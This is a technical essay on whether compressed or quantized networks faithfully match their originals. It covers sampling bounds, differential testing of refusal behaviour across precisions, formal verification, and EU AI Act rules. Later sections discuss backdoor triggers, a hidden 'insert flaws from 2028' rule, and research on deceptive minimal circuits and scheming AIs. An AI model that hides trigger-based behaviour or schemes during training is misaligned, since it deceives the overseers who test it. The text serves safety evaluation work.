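As with the toy network, the stored weights describe the original network's function only if we choose inputs and a tolerance for which the original and quantized networks agree. Two full-precision networks in the same cell share one quantized version, so if they give different answers to an input, that version must disagree with at least one of them. For any set of requests, if the two networks disagree on 80% of the set, the quantized version disagrees with at least one of them on 40% or more of it.

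StarCoder-3b's secure coding rate fell by 80 points at 8 bits, so the original and quantized models must differ on at least 80% of the test cases in whether their code is secure. If such cases make up 1% of all requests, they could add as little as 0.8 percentage points to the overall disagreement rate. The 8-bit file could then describe the original model within a tolerance of 1%, provided that the two agree on almost everything else. But the same file describes the original model very poorly for someone who asks only for this kind of code.

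Requests for code are common, so a rare input doesn't explain the insecure code. The usual tests include such requests but don't check whether the code is secure. In the unlearning experiments, developers would have asked the right questions, but of the model before it was quantized. Only the tool-using models need an unusual input as well as quantization, which makes their behavior much harder to find by sampling ordinary requests.

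These failures also don't show that describing the original function takes more bits than the quantized file contains. When Egashira and colleagues added noise to Phi-2 before rounding it, the file still used 8 bits for each quantized weight. The resulting model wrote secure code 97.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the original. Ordinary rounding produced a file that described a different function, but a file of the same size could describe the original's behavior well on that test.

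## How can disagreements on rare inputs be found or ruled out?

An engineer with both a network and its compressed version can run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Testing random inputs gives an estimate of how often the two disagree. A deliberate search can find an input where they disagree, and a mathematical proof can rule out large disagreements over a whole region of inputs.

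### Random sampling

Suppose the engineer draws N inputs independently from some distribution, and the two networks agree on all of them. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^N. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/N,

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A higher rate would produce such a clean test less than 5% of the time, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate. The earlier tests of Qwen3-4B used 300 prompts each, so even a perfect result could only have put the rate below 1%.

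Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Suppose two versions of a model disagree on one request in ten million. A test of 100,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including a disagreement, but a billion requests a day would include about 100. If the test finds no disagreements, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 a day at that volume. Lowering that bound to one in ten million would take about 30 million prompts without a disagreement.

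A clean test needs a fairly coarse definition of "disagreement", because two versions of a language model rarely write identical texts. Instead of comparing texts, the engineer might check whether both versions write secure code, but then someone has to judge each answer, and the judge will sometimes be wrong. The inputs must also be independent. If the 100,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 basic requests, the effective sample size may be closer to 100.

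The bound holds only for the distribution that the inputs came from. If a new distribution makes inputs up to 100 times as likely, the earlier rule for changes of distribution raises the bound after 100,000 clean prompts to 0.3%. If it makes them up to about 33,000 times as likely, the bound reaches 100% and is useless.

### Accuracy at every input

Taking more samples is not a realistic way to cover every input. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, calculate how many samples it takes to reconstruct an unknown ReLU network from its outputs. They consider networks with d inputs, L layers of at most 3d units each, and no weight larger than c. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 at every input takes at least

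2^d × c^(dL) × (3d)^(d(L−2)) samples.

With 15 inputs, seven layers and weights no larger than 2, the number of samples needed is about 10^160, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Choosing each sample based on earlier answers doesn't remove this requirement. If only the average error has to be small, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

Disagreements on rare inputs are hard to find or rule out because a deep network can produce a very narrow spike, like the tiny boxes in Stargalla and colleagues' networks. Some other families of functions can't do this. For example, m samples determine a polynomial in one variable if its degree is less than m. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19.

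The theorem is about learning an unknown network, but the same problem arises when comparing two known ones. The difference between two ReLU networks is itself a ReLU network, and it could be zero everywhere except in one spike. However, the theorem describes the worst case for a given network shape. It also limits only methods that use outputs alone, and an engineer with both versions has their weights as well.

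### Events too rare to sample

If an event happens much less than once in n inputs, n random samples almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compare other methods for estimating such probabilities. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight artificial input distributions with independent tokens. The event was a particular token being the model's top prediction. They first took 4.3 billion samples from each distribution and chose tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

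Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes a rare event more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the inputs that cause the event have a total probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes each of them 100,000 times as likely. About a tenth of the samples then show the event. Counting each of these as 1/100,000 of a sample gives 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, which is the original probability.

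The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal numbers just before the output. The better of two such methods splits each sample's numbers into two parts and combines parts from different samples, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion combinations. This treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. Importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling.

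Importance sampling has to find at least a few inputs that cause the event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest events the search often finds none, so the estimate is zero. The paper's method works on the model's internal numbers and approaches the event in stages. If one sample in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, six stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a million.

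The best method depends on the relative importance of overestimates and underestimates. When they counted about equally, the staged method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method with that bias may be preferable when auditing for catastrophic failures.

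In principle, the same methods could estimate how often two versions of a network disagree, by running both on each input and treating a disagreement as the event. But both studies used small transformers and simple input distributions, and neither approach would be likely to detect the 64-bit trigger described earlier. A partly correct trigger has no effect on the output, so the output can't guide a search toward the full trigger. The network's internal numbers on ordinary inputs may also contain no trace of the trigger.

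Jones and colleagues study much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows some unwanted behavior. This probability can be above zero even if the behavior never appears in the test. The highest p in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, and they find that −ln p for this highest value roughly follows a power law in the number of queries.

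For example, suppose the highest p is about one in nine million among 100 queries and one in 3,000 among 1,000 queries. −ln p has fallen from 16 to 8. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the highest p will be about 2% among 10,000 queries and 14% among 100,000. In the paper's tests of misuse, 86% of the forecasts made from 900 queries for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and 34% were too low.

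These forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they rely on a gradual trend. If a model reacts to one secret phrase and to nothing similar, the probabilities for other queries will show no sign of the phrase, and the forecast will miss it.

### Searching for disagreements

Software engineers often look for bugs by differential testing, which means giving the same input to two programs that should behave alike and comparing the outputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, apply this to a single language model running at two precisions. Their tool, PrecisionDiff, uses information from both versions to search for inputs where their answers are likely to differ.

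The 50 test cases were requests that the models should refuse. A search succeeded if it found an input for which one chosen version complied and the other refused. The table shows the share of successful searches when the two versions used the 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2% | 0% |
| Fuzzing (repeated small mutations) | 8% | 0% |
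| Genetic algorithm | 8% | 0% |
| Search guided by one version only | 50% | 8% |
| PrecisionDiff | 72% | 68% |

With a longer search, PrecisionDiff succeeded in an average of 84% of cases across four models for this pair of formats, and in 99.5% for 16-bit and 8-bit integers. As a control, Wang and colleagues ran two copies at the same precision and got bit-for-bit identical outputs, so the differences came from the precision.

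A success rate of 72% means that in 72% of the cases, an extensive search found at least one input that separated the two versions. It is not the share of requests on which they disagree, and the poor results of random search suggest that such inputs are rare. The automatic check covered only the first sentence of an answer, so it could count an answer as compliant even if the rest was useless.

Still, one such input is enough to prove that two versions don't agree everywhere, however rarely it occurs. Anyone with the same software and hardware can run both versions on it and see the difference.

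A failed search is much weaker evidence of agreement. On Llama-2-7B, random search, fuzzing and the genetic algorithm found no disagreements in any of 50 cases, but PrecisionDiff found them in 34. Someone who had tried only the first three methods might have concluded that the two versions always agreed.

A failed search for disagreements is even weaker evidence that none exist if someone may have hidden them on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how to alter any classifier so that anyone who sees only its outputs and lacks a secret key cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes hidden changes that no algorithm can detect from the weights, even with unlimited computing power.

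The effects of ordinary rounding are not hidden in this way, so a thorough search that finds no disagreement is some evidence that none exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same search succeeds when a disagreement is known to exist. An engineer could measure this by adding known differences to a copy of the network and checking how many the search finds.

### Proving agreement over a region

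A proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that nobody would think to try. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, look for proofs that a network and its quantized version never differ by more than a worst-case tolerance near a chosen input. They illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

- unit 1 = relu(1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂)
- unit 2 = relu(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂)
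- output = 0.3 × unit 1 + 0.7 × unit 2

Rounding each weight to the nearest quarter gives 1.25 and −0.25 for unit 1, −0.75 and 0.75 for unit 2, and 0.25 and 0.75 for the output. QEBVerif can also handle rounded inputs and unit outputs, but this example rounds only the weights to keep the calculation short. Let x₁ range from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6.

In unit 1, rounding changes the sum by 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂, which is between −0.01 and 0.03. In unit 2, it changes the sum by −0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂, which is between −0.07 and −0.03. Unit 1 is always on in this region, so its output changes by the same amount as its sum. Unit 2 is sometimes off, so its output changes by between −0.07 and 0. Before rounding, unit 1's output is between 0.36 and 0.92 and unit 2's is between 0 and 0.2. The change in the final output is

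0.25 × (change in unit 1) + 0.75 × (change in unit 2) − 0.05 × (unit 1) + 0.05 × (unit 2).

Taking the lowest and highest possible value of each term shows that this is between −0.101 and −0.0005, so the two networks differ by at most 0.101 in the region. The largest difference is 0.072, when x₁ and x₂ are both 0.6. The bound is higher because it adds up the worst case of every term, and no single input produces them all.

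A cruder method would calculate each network's range separately and subtract one from the other. For unit 1, the original range is 0.36 to 0.92 and the rounded one is 0.35 to 0.95, so the change could be anywhere from −0.57 to 0.59. Tracking the difference directly gave a range of −0.01 to 0.03.

The slack tends to build up from layer to layer. If the bound is too loose, QEBVerif passes the problem to an optimization program that can always settle it in principle but may take too long. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, the largest of which had about four million weights. The smaller networks came from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the others classified handwritten digits.

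For the digits, each region contained every image whose pixels all differed from a test image's by at most 3 brightness levels out of 255. That makes at least 4^784 images per region, or about 10^472, so one proof covers far more inputs than any sample could. But these images are all near-copies of the test image, and the proof doesn't apply to images outside the region.

In the smallest digit network, the interval calculation proved 88 of 150 proposed bounds at 4 bits and 136 at 8 bits. In the largest, it proved only 1 at 4 bits and 27 at 8 bits. Some of the unproved bounds may be false, so we can't tell from these counts how many true bounds went unproved because the calculated intervals were too wide. Quantizing the largest network to 4 bits lowered its accuracy only from 97.97% to 97.71%, so the change in accuracy didn't indicate how hard the bounds would be to prove.

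### Asking for less than full agreement

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether two ReLU classifiers always choose the same class is coNP-complete. So is deciding whether their outputs always stay within a tolerance of each other, the problem in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*. The 2024 paper also reports that tracking the difference between the networks from layer to layer, which greatly speeds up proofs about a tolerance, doesn't help prove that the classes always match. This is probably because even a tiny difference can change the chosen class when the top two scores are close.

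Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, in which a classifier's confidence determines where agreement matters. Their tool proved this property in more than four times as many cases as a leading general-purpose verifier, and the property can hold over larger parts of the input space. It can exclude many of the near-ties between classes that compression changes most easily. A network that confidently gives the wrong answer to a trigger would still violate it. But the property depends on confidence being meaningful, and networks are sometimes confident for no good reason.

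*MUC-G4* (2025) saves time in a different way, by reusing what a verifier learned from the original network when it checks the compressed one.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, relax the requirement further. They argue that worst-case checks are too strict for many uses, because one bad input, however rare, makes them fail. Their method proves that the outputs are close on at least a given share of a region, such as 99.99%. It bounds the difference in outputs from below and above with linear functions of the input, then calculates how often those bounds can exceed the tolerance.

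Their largest network had five layers of 2,048 units and about 23 million weights, and it classified CIFAR-10 images. They removed between 1% and 15% of the network and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary. With 5% removed, they could certify a range of pixel changes 20% wider than a worst-case method could. They leave transformers to future work.

A certificate that allows exceptions again depends on an input distribution, here a uniform one over the region. It doesn't rule out a trigger that occupies less than 0.01% of the region. Random sampling can provide nearly the same guarantee for a network of any size. If 30,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the region show no difference above the tolerance, the 3/N rule implies with 95% confidence that the difference is within tolerance on at least 99.99% of the region. The proof removes the remaining 5% of doubt, but that may not justify the extra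 work in most applications.

### Guarantees for language models

Some guarantees extend to language models, but they cover much less than a whole region of inputs. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) identifies large sets of changes to the output layers of GPT-2 and OLMoE that provably leave the models' predictions unchanged. The certificates cover only changes too small to overcome the top-scoring token's margin over the other tokens.

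Another kind of bound adds up errors from each part of the network. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) derives one by replacing the parts with quantized versions one at a time. Each replacement causes a local error, which the rest of the network can enlarge by at most a certain factor. Multiplying each error by its factor and adding the results gives an upper bound on the total change in the output. The local errors vary from input to input, so the bound on how often predictions change depends on the input distribution.

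*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) calculates error bounds while the model runs, so inputs don't have to be chosen in advance. The system quantizes a language model's stored keys and values, not its weights. For each new token, it bounds the error in each attention head on the current text. If a check suggests that the error may be too large, the system switches to the full-precision numbers. With Llama 3.1-8B and texts of up to 128,000 tokens, it matched the full-precision model on language modeling and retrieval, apart from random variation. It also recovered from severe failures that occurred with simple quantization.

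These bounds apply to one attention head at one step, and Calver does not claim that they guarantee the model's final answer. Small errors in many heads could still add up to a different token. The system must also keep all the full-precision keys and values in the computer's ordinary memory, about 16 gigabytes for the longest texts, so it saves space on the graphics processor but doesn't reduce the total information stored.

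## Which input distribution should a safety claim use?

A developer who compresses a model for release has to choose the inputs on which the compressed and original versions must agree. That choice can determine whether the same compressed model passes or fails. For example, a chat model might receive four kinds of request, and the developer might count a disagreement only when the difference matters, such as when one version answers a request that the other refuses. The figures in this example are invented.

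| Kind of request | Share of training text | Share of user requests | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 95% | 89.9% | 0.5% |
| Code | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Math | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Dangerous | 0% | 0.1% | 30% |

The overall rate depends on how we combine the four kinds:

| Inputs | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.57% |
| Expected user requests | 0.66% |
| Equal parts everyday, code and math | 1.2% |
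| User requests weighted by harm | 27% |
| The worst of the four kinds | 30% |
| The worst single input | 100% |

With a tolerance of 1%, the compressed file describes the original model on training data and on user requests, but not on any other input distribution in the table.

### Training data, user requests and balanced mixes

A short description that fits the training data mainly supports predictions about more data of the same kind. There are fewer than 2^1001 descriptions of at most 1,000 bits. A classifier that is wrong on a share p of inputs gets N random examples right with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that any classifier with such a short description and an error rate of at least p gets all N right is therefore at most 2^1001 × (1 − p)^N. With 100,000 examples, this limit is below 5% when p is 0.7%. So if training finds a 1,000-bit classifier that gets all 100,000 examples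 right, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 0.7% of new examples of the same kind, even without a separate test.

Language models are far too large for this guarantee to help. For a model described in 32 billion bits (8 billion weights at 4 bits each), limiting the error to 1% would take about two trillion independent examples, and the model would have to fit all of them perfectly. The guarantee also covers only the distribution the examples came from, and the training text in the table contains no dangerous requests.

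Accuracy on expected user requests supports a claim about what the average user will experience, so it suits a developer who wants to know whether customers will notice the compression. But rare requests barely affect the measured accuracy, and the distribution changes as people find new uses for the model. A developer who publishes the weights may never see the requests.

A balanced mix protects less common abilities better, as the pruning experiments with balanced calibration data showed for code. If m kinds of request have equal shares, the disagreement rate on any one kind is at most m times the overall rate. An overall rate of 1.2% on three kinds therefore limits the rate on each to 3.6%, but it doesn't limit the rate on kinds left out of the mix.

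Setting the tolerance for each kind separately is stricter. If the two versions disagree on at most 1% of each of the four kinds, they disagree on at most 1% of any mixture of them, so nobody has to predict how often each kind will occur. But the rate for each kind is an average, so the two versions could still disagree often on a rare type of request within that kind.

### Weighting requests by harm

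The harm-weighted figure comes from a short calculation. Let D(x) be the probability of request x, and let h(x) be the harm that results if the compressed model's answer to x differs from the original's. Then

expected harm = Σ D(x) h(x), summed over the requests where the two versions disagree.

Let H be the average of h(x) over all requests, whether or not the versions disagree. Define a new distribution D_h(x) = D(x) h(x) / H, which makes each request more likely in proportion to its harm. Substituting it gives

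expected harm = H × (disagreement rate under D_h).

Suppose 0.1% of requests are dangerous, and a disagreement on a dangerous request does 10,000 times as much harm as one on any other request. If we weight requests by harm, the dangerous ones have a total weight of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, and the rest have a total weight of 0.999. Dangerous requests therefore get 10/10.999, or about 91%, of the weight.

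Weighting requests by harm makes testing much more efficient. A sample of 300 ordinary user requests has a 74% chance of containing no dangerous ones, while a harm-weighted sample of the same size contains about 273. If the two versions agree on the whole harm-weighted sample, the 3/N rule limits the harm-weighted disagreement rate to 1%. The same guarantee would take about 273,000 ordinary requests without a disagreement, because the weighting makes some requests 909 times as likely.

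The weights are only as accurate as the harm estimates. If dangerous requests were 1,000 times as harmful as the others instead of 10,000 times, they would get 50% of the weight, and at 100 times they would get 9%. Requests that cause a kind of harm nobody thought of get almost no weight.

The harm also depends on the new answer, since a compressed model that refuses where the original complied may do no harm. The formula becomes an upper limit if it uses the greatest harm that any different answer could cause. Adding up the harm of separate requests can also be misleading, because a second copy of a working weapon recipe adds little once an attacker has the first.

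Estimates of real risks are often too coarse for this calculation. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for developers of the most capable models to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Developers can use ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", which don't determine whether dangerous requests should get 9% of the weight or 91%.

### An opponent who chooses last

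No fixed distribution can represent an opponent who sees the released model and then chooses an input. If there are 10^50 possible inputs, the least likely has a probability of 10^-50 or less, so a disagreement on that input alone changes the average error by no more than 10^-50. A tolerance small enough to rule out that disagreement would require the description to be right on every input. With any larger tolerance, the description can be wrong on that input, and an opponent who finds it can send it every time.

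The outcome is different if the opponent has to choose an input before the service chooses a description. Suppose a service has many short descriptions of the same function and picks one at random for each request. The opponent knows the probabilities but not which description will answer. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a single hardest input distribution, and the lowest error rate the service can guarantee on every input equals the error rate of the best single description under that distribution.

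For a yes-or-no function, the theorem also limits how much longer an exact description must be than an approximate one. Suppose that for every input distribution, some description of at most L bits is wrong at most 1% of the time. The theorem then implies that some random mix of these descriptions has at most a 1% chance of being wrong on any given input. If we draw 72 descriptions from the mix and take a majority vote, the vote is wrong on any given input with probability below 10^-50. With 10^50 inputs, the expected number of errors is therefore less than one, so some set of 72 descriptions must have a majority vote that is right on every input. Listing those descriptions gives an exact description of at most about 72L bits.

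If a function is simple under every input distribution, its exact description can't be vastly more complex. A large gap appears only when we measure complexity under a convenient distribution. For example, under uniform inputs, a description can leave out the 64-bit trigger with almost no loss of accuracy.

For real language models, the known ways of meeting a worst-case demand take a lot of storage. Preserving Llama-3.3-70B's benchmark scores took about 32 gigabytes, while bit-exact compression would take about 97. The extra 65 gigabytes may not all be necessary, since Qiu and colleagues' code can describe some networks exactly in far fewer bits.

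### Is there room for a hidden behavior?

A short description of a network doesn't rule out a second, hidden behavior if the description only has to be accurate on average. The hidden behavior may occur on the inputs where the description is wrong.

The argument is stronger when the description is exact. If 1,000 bits describe everything a network does on every input, the network can't output a secret list of 10,000 random bits. But many hidden behaviors require very little information beyond a model's ordinary abilities. For example, a model that already understands dates, computer code and security flaws could follow the rule "from 2028 on, put a flaw in the code".

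To show that even a short rule doesn't fit, we would need to know that the visible behavior alone takes up nearly all the bits. That requires a lower bound on the behavior's description length, but compression gives only upper bounds. Chaitin proved in the 1970s that a consistent system of mathematical proof can't establish that any particular object's Kolmogorov complexity is above some constant that depends on the system. We can therefore get lower bounds only in special cases, such as when we know that someone generated a string by tossing coins.

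The measurements are also too coarse to detect the hidden rule, which might take fewer than a hundred bits to describe. The best lossless code described earlier comes within 0.01 bits per weight of its theoretical limit, which is a gap of ten billion bits for a model with a trillion weights.

### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

The argument is more promising if we have the smallest possible description and not merely a short one. In *Open question* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops. A daemon, in his usage, is a program with its own goal that predicts well only because doing so serves that goal. He imagined finding one while searching for an algorithm that has made good predictions. When circumstances change, the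 daemon may start making predictions that help it at the user's expense.

Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit that predicts well could not contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether to predict well, and during the search it always concludes that it should. A circuit that predicts well without this reasoning would be smaller.

If a gate gives the same output on every input the circuit must handle, we can replace it with a constant, so the smallest circuit contains no such gate. That circuit would therefore not include a gate that checks whether testing is still under way if the gate outputs "yes" on all of those inputs.

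This reasoning depends on which inputs we require. One natural definition is that a circuit solves a problem if its average score, under a fixed input distribution and scoring rule, is high enough. The smallest such circuit can then do anything on inputs outside the distribution. For example, computers can store the digits 0 to 9 in four bits, which leaves six of the sixteen patterns unused. A circuit can detect an 8 or 9 by copying the first bit, which takes no gates. This circuit also outputs 1 on all six unused patterns, and it would need extra gates to output 0 there.

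Minimality works against a separate mechanism for misbehaving later, because that mechanism would require extra gates. But the smallest circuit could still behave harmfully on other inputs.

Christiano pointed out that a proof would be difficult to find because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and because a daemon's parts could be so entangled, perhaps even deliberately encrypted, that no efficient method could extract the smaller circuit. He also thought the question had little direct importance for practical AI, because realistic training favors short programs as well as fast ones. A loop that runs a million times can be written as a short program, but a circuit needs a million copies of the loop's contents.

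### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can misbehave if the problem requires learning. For a large set of tasks such as "classify this image using these training examples", the smallest circuit might run a learning procedure on the examples and then use the model that the procedure produces. That model need not be minimal, even though the circuit is. If the procedure favors simple models, and the simplest model for some task is deceptive, the circuit will run a deceptive model on that task.

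The formal part of the argument combines all the tasks into one large task that begins by drawing one of them at random. A circuit performs well enough on the large task exactly when it performs well enough on average across the original tasks, so the same circuit is still the smallest, and it is still deceptive on the bad task.

A commenter on the post noticed that the proof never uses the learning procedure. It needs only a circuit that is the smallest with a given average score and deceptive on at least one task. The procedure serves to make it plausible that such a circuit exists. Another commenter doubted this, because a circuit could save time by storing a good solution for each task instead of searching for one. Hubinger answered that a table of stored solutions grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure doesn't, so learning eventually takes a smaller circuit. The second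 commenter accepted this for lookup tables but still expected good direct methods to beat a search. I see no way to settle this without knowing the tasks.

Hubinger's notion of simplicity covers the tasks in the set and places a condition on a circuit's average score across them. With 1,000 equally likely tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, a circuit with an average of 0.99 can score zero on ten of them. Requiring a good score on every task would exclude those failures, but only if the scoring rule gives harmful answers low scores. Hubinger concluded that penalizing computing time can't be the whole solution to deception, though it might be part of one.

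### Simplicity and scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if people use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme. He considers several arguments, including Hubinger's argument that schemers can have simpler goals.

His estimate that a simpler goal saves at most about 50 weights is based on how a model might refer to a concept. Any model that does well in training needs concepts such as honesty, whether or not it values honesty, so specifying its goal only takes the extra bits needed to mark one concept as the goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50-bit labels are enough to tell them apart, so a scheming goal with the shortest possible label saves at most 50 bits compared with a typical goal.

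Carlsmith thinks simplicity most plausibly matters because it frees weights for other uses, which improves performance. If so, such a tiny saving should hardly matter. But he also considers that training might favor simple functions from the start. If every extra bit halved a function's chance of being chosen, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, regardless of the network's size.

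I don't think we can rely on that factor either. The choice of programming language can easily change a description's length by more than 50 bits, and nobody has shown that real training favors shorter functions so precisely. Carlsmith adds that a schemer may need extra weights to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which could cancel the saving. He also doubts the argument's apparent prediction that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins would end up with that goal.

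This comparison uses the training inputs only to select the models that earn the highest reward. It then ranks those models by simplicity, measured by the number of weights their goals use. Like Hubinger's version, it measures the simplicity of an algorithm inside the network, not of the network's function on any set of inputs.

### Predicting behavior beyond the training data

Complexity measured on training data may still help predict behavior elsewhere. A network uses the same weights for every input, so a general rule learned from training examples can also work on unfamiliar ones. In DeMoss and colleagues' experiments, the compressed size of the networks fell as they switched from memorizing sums to using a general rule.

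A bias toward simple functions would be another reason. Suppose two functions agree on all the training data, but one takes 100 bits to describe over all inputs and the other takes 110. If training produces each function with a probability that halves for every extra bit, the shorter one is about 1,000 times as likely. By the same reasoning, training would almost never produce a random 64-bit trigger by accident. The bias doesn't protect against an attacker, who doesn't choose functions according to these probabilities.

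*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should try to predict properties such as robustness and safety from the training process instead of only testing finished models. Researchers already routinely predict average loss. The paper cites evidence that earlier checkpoints of a model are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the model will have memorized by the end of training. It also cites studies in which small changes to the training data determined whether a network learned a grammatical rule or a superficial shortcut, and others in which even the random starting weights affected the result.

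Those findings suggest that training contains useful information about how a network behaves on other inputs, but that one complexity figure probably won't capture it. Researchers could test this by measuring the complexity of many networks on their training data and checking whether it predicts their failures on new kinds of input. A strong correlation would be valuable for safety work, but the training-data figure still wouldn't be a description length for what the network does on those new inputs.

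### Which version is the claim about?

A safety claim may concern the full-precision weights, a quantized file, or a complete service with its own filters and software. It may also concern a training method, and then evidence from one network is weak because another training run could turn out differently.

Evidence about an original model applies to its compressed version only as far as the two agree. For any one input distribution,

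misbehavior rate of the compressed model ≤ misbehavior rate of the original + disagreement rate.

If the original model misbehaves on 1% of dangerous requests and the compressed model disagrees with it on 3% of them, the compressed model misbehaves on at most 4%. This limit holds only if both rates are measured on the same distribution. The 0.66% disagreement rate on all user requests in the first example gives no useful limit for dangerous requests, because they make up only 0.1% of the total and the models could disagree on every one.

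Pruning with ordinary text might also remove the weights behind a trigger, because those weights have little effect on the calibration data. The pruned model would then lack a danger that the original has, so testing the pruned model would not reveal that danger.

### Compressed versions under EU rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention quantization. If the original provider quantizes a model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, so the provider's duties continue to apply. For the most capable models, these duties include assessing and reducing large-scale risks throughout the model's life.

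Someone else who quantizes the model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original.

Ordinary quantization is far below this threshold. Calibrating on 262,000 tokens processes less than a ten-millionth as much text as training on ten trillion tokens. The amount of computation is a poor guide here, because rounding can change behavior a great deal with very little computation. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a particular quantized model poses a significantly different risk.

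The *Code of Practice* defines a "model" to cover every version that contributes to the systemic risk, including widely used ones. A popular compressed version from the same developer should count, though the code doesn't mention quantization. Developers who sign the code must describe the versions they release and any differences between those versions' risks and safeguards. If a deliberate change seriously undermines the case for a model's safety, they must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed version.

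The code also requires evaluations to match both the model's expected use and the skills of people who might misuse it. Tests of safeguards must include adversarial pressure, such as attempts to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse. These requirements are closer to taking the worst of several input distributions than to averaging over typical requests, although the code sets no numerical tolerance for disagreement between versions.

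One exemption could let a compressed version avoid some of this scrutiny. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already completed the process, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators to test it. To qualify, it must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. There must also be no known difference, for example in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

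A quantized model usually passes a test that checks only for increased abilities. The 4-bit models in Kadadekar's audit that kept their quality but refused far fewer harmful requests might pass it easily. They are much too small for these rules to cover, but a larger model could change in the same way. The last condition should exclude such a model, but only if someone has measured refusals after quantization. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, includes a section on similarly safe or safer models in its template for company safety frameworks, so companies that adopt the template will have to decide how to apply the exemption.

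The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. The EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions aren't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

Separate rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under these rules, a "substantial modification" can trigger a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still writing guidelines on which modifications count as substantial, and that companies won't have to comply with the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.
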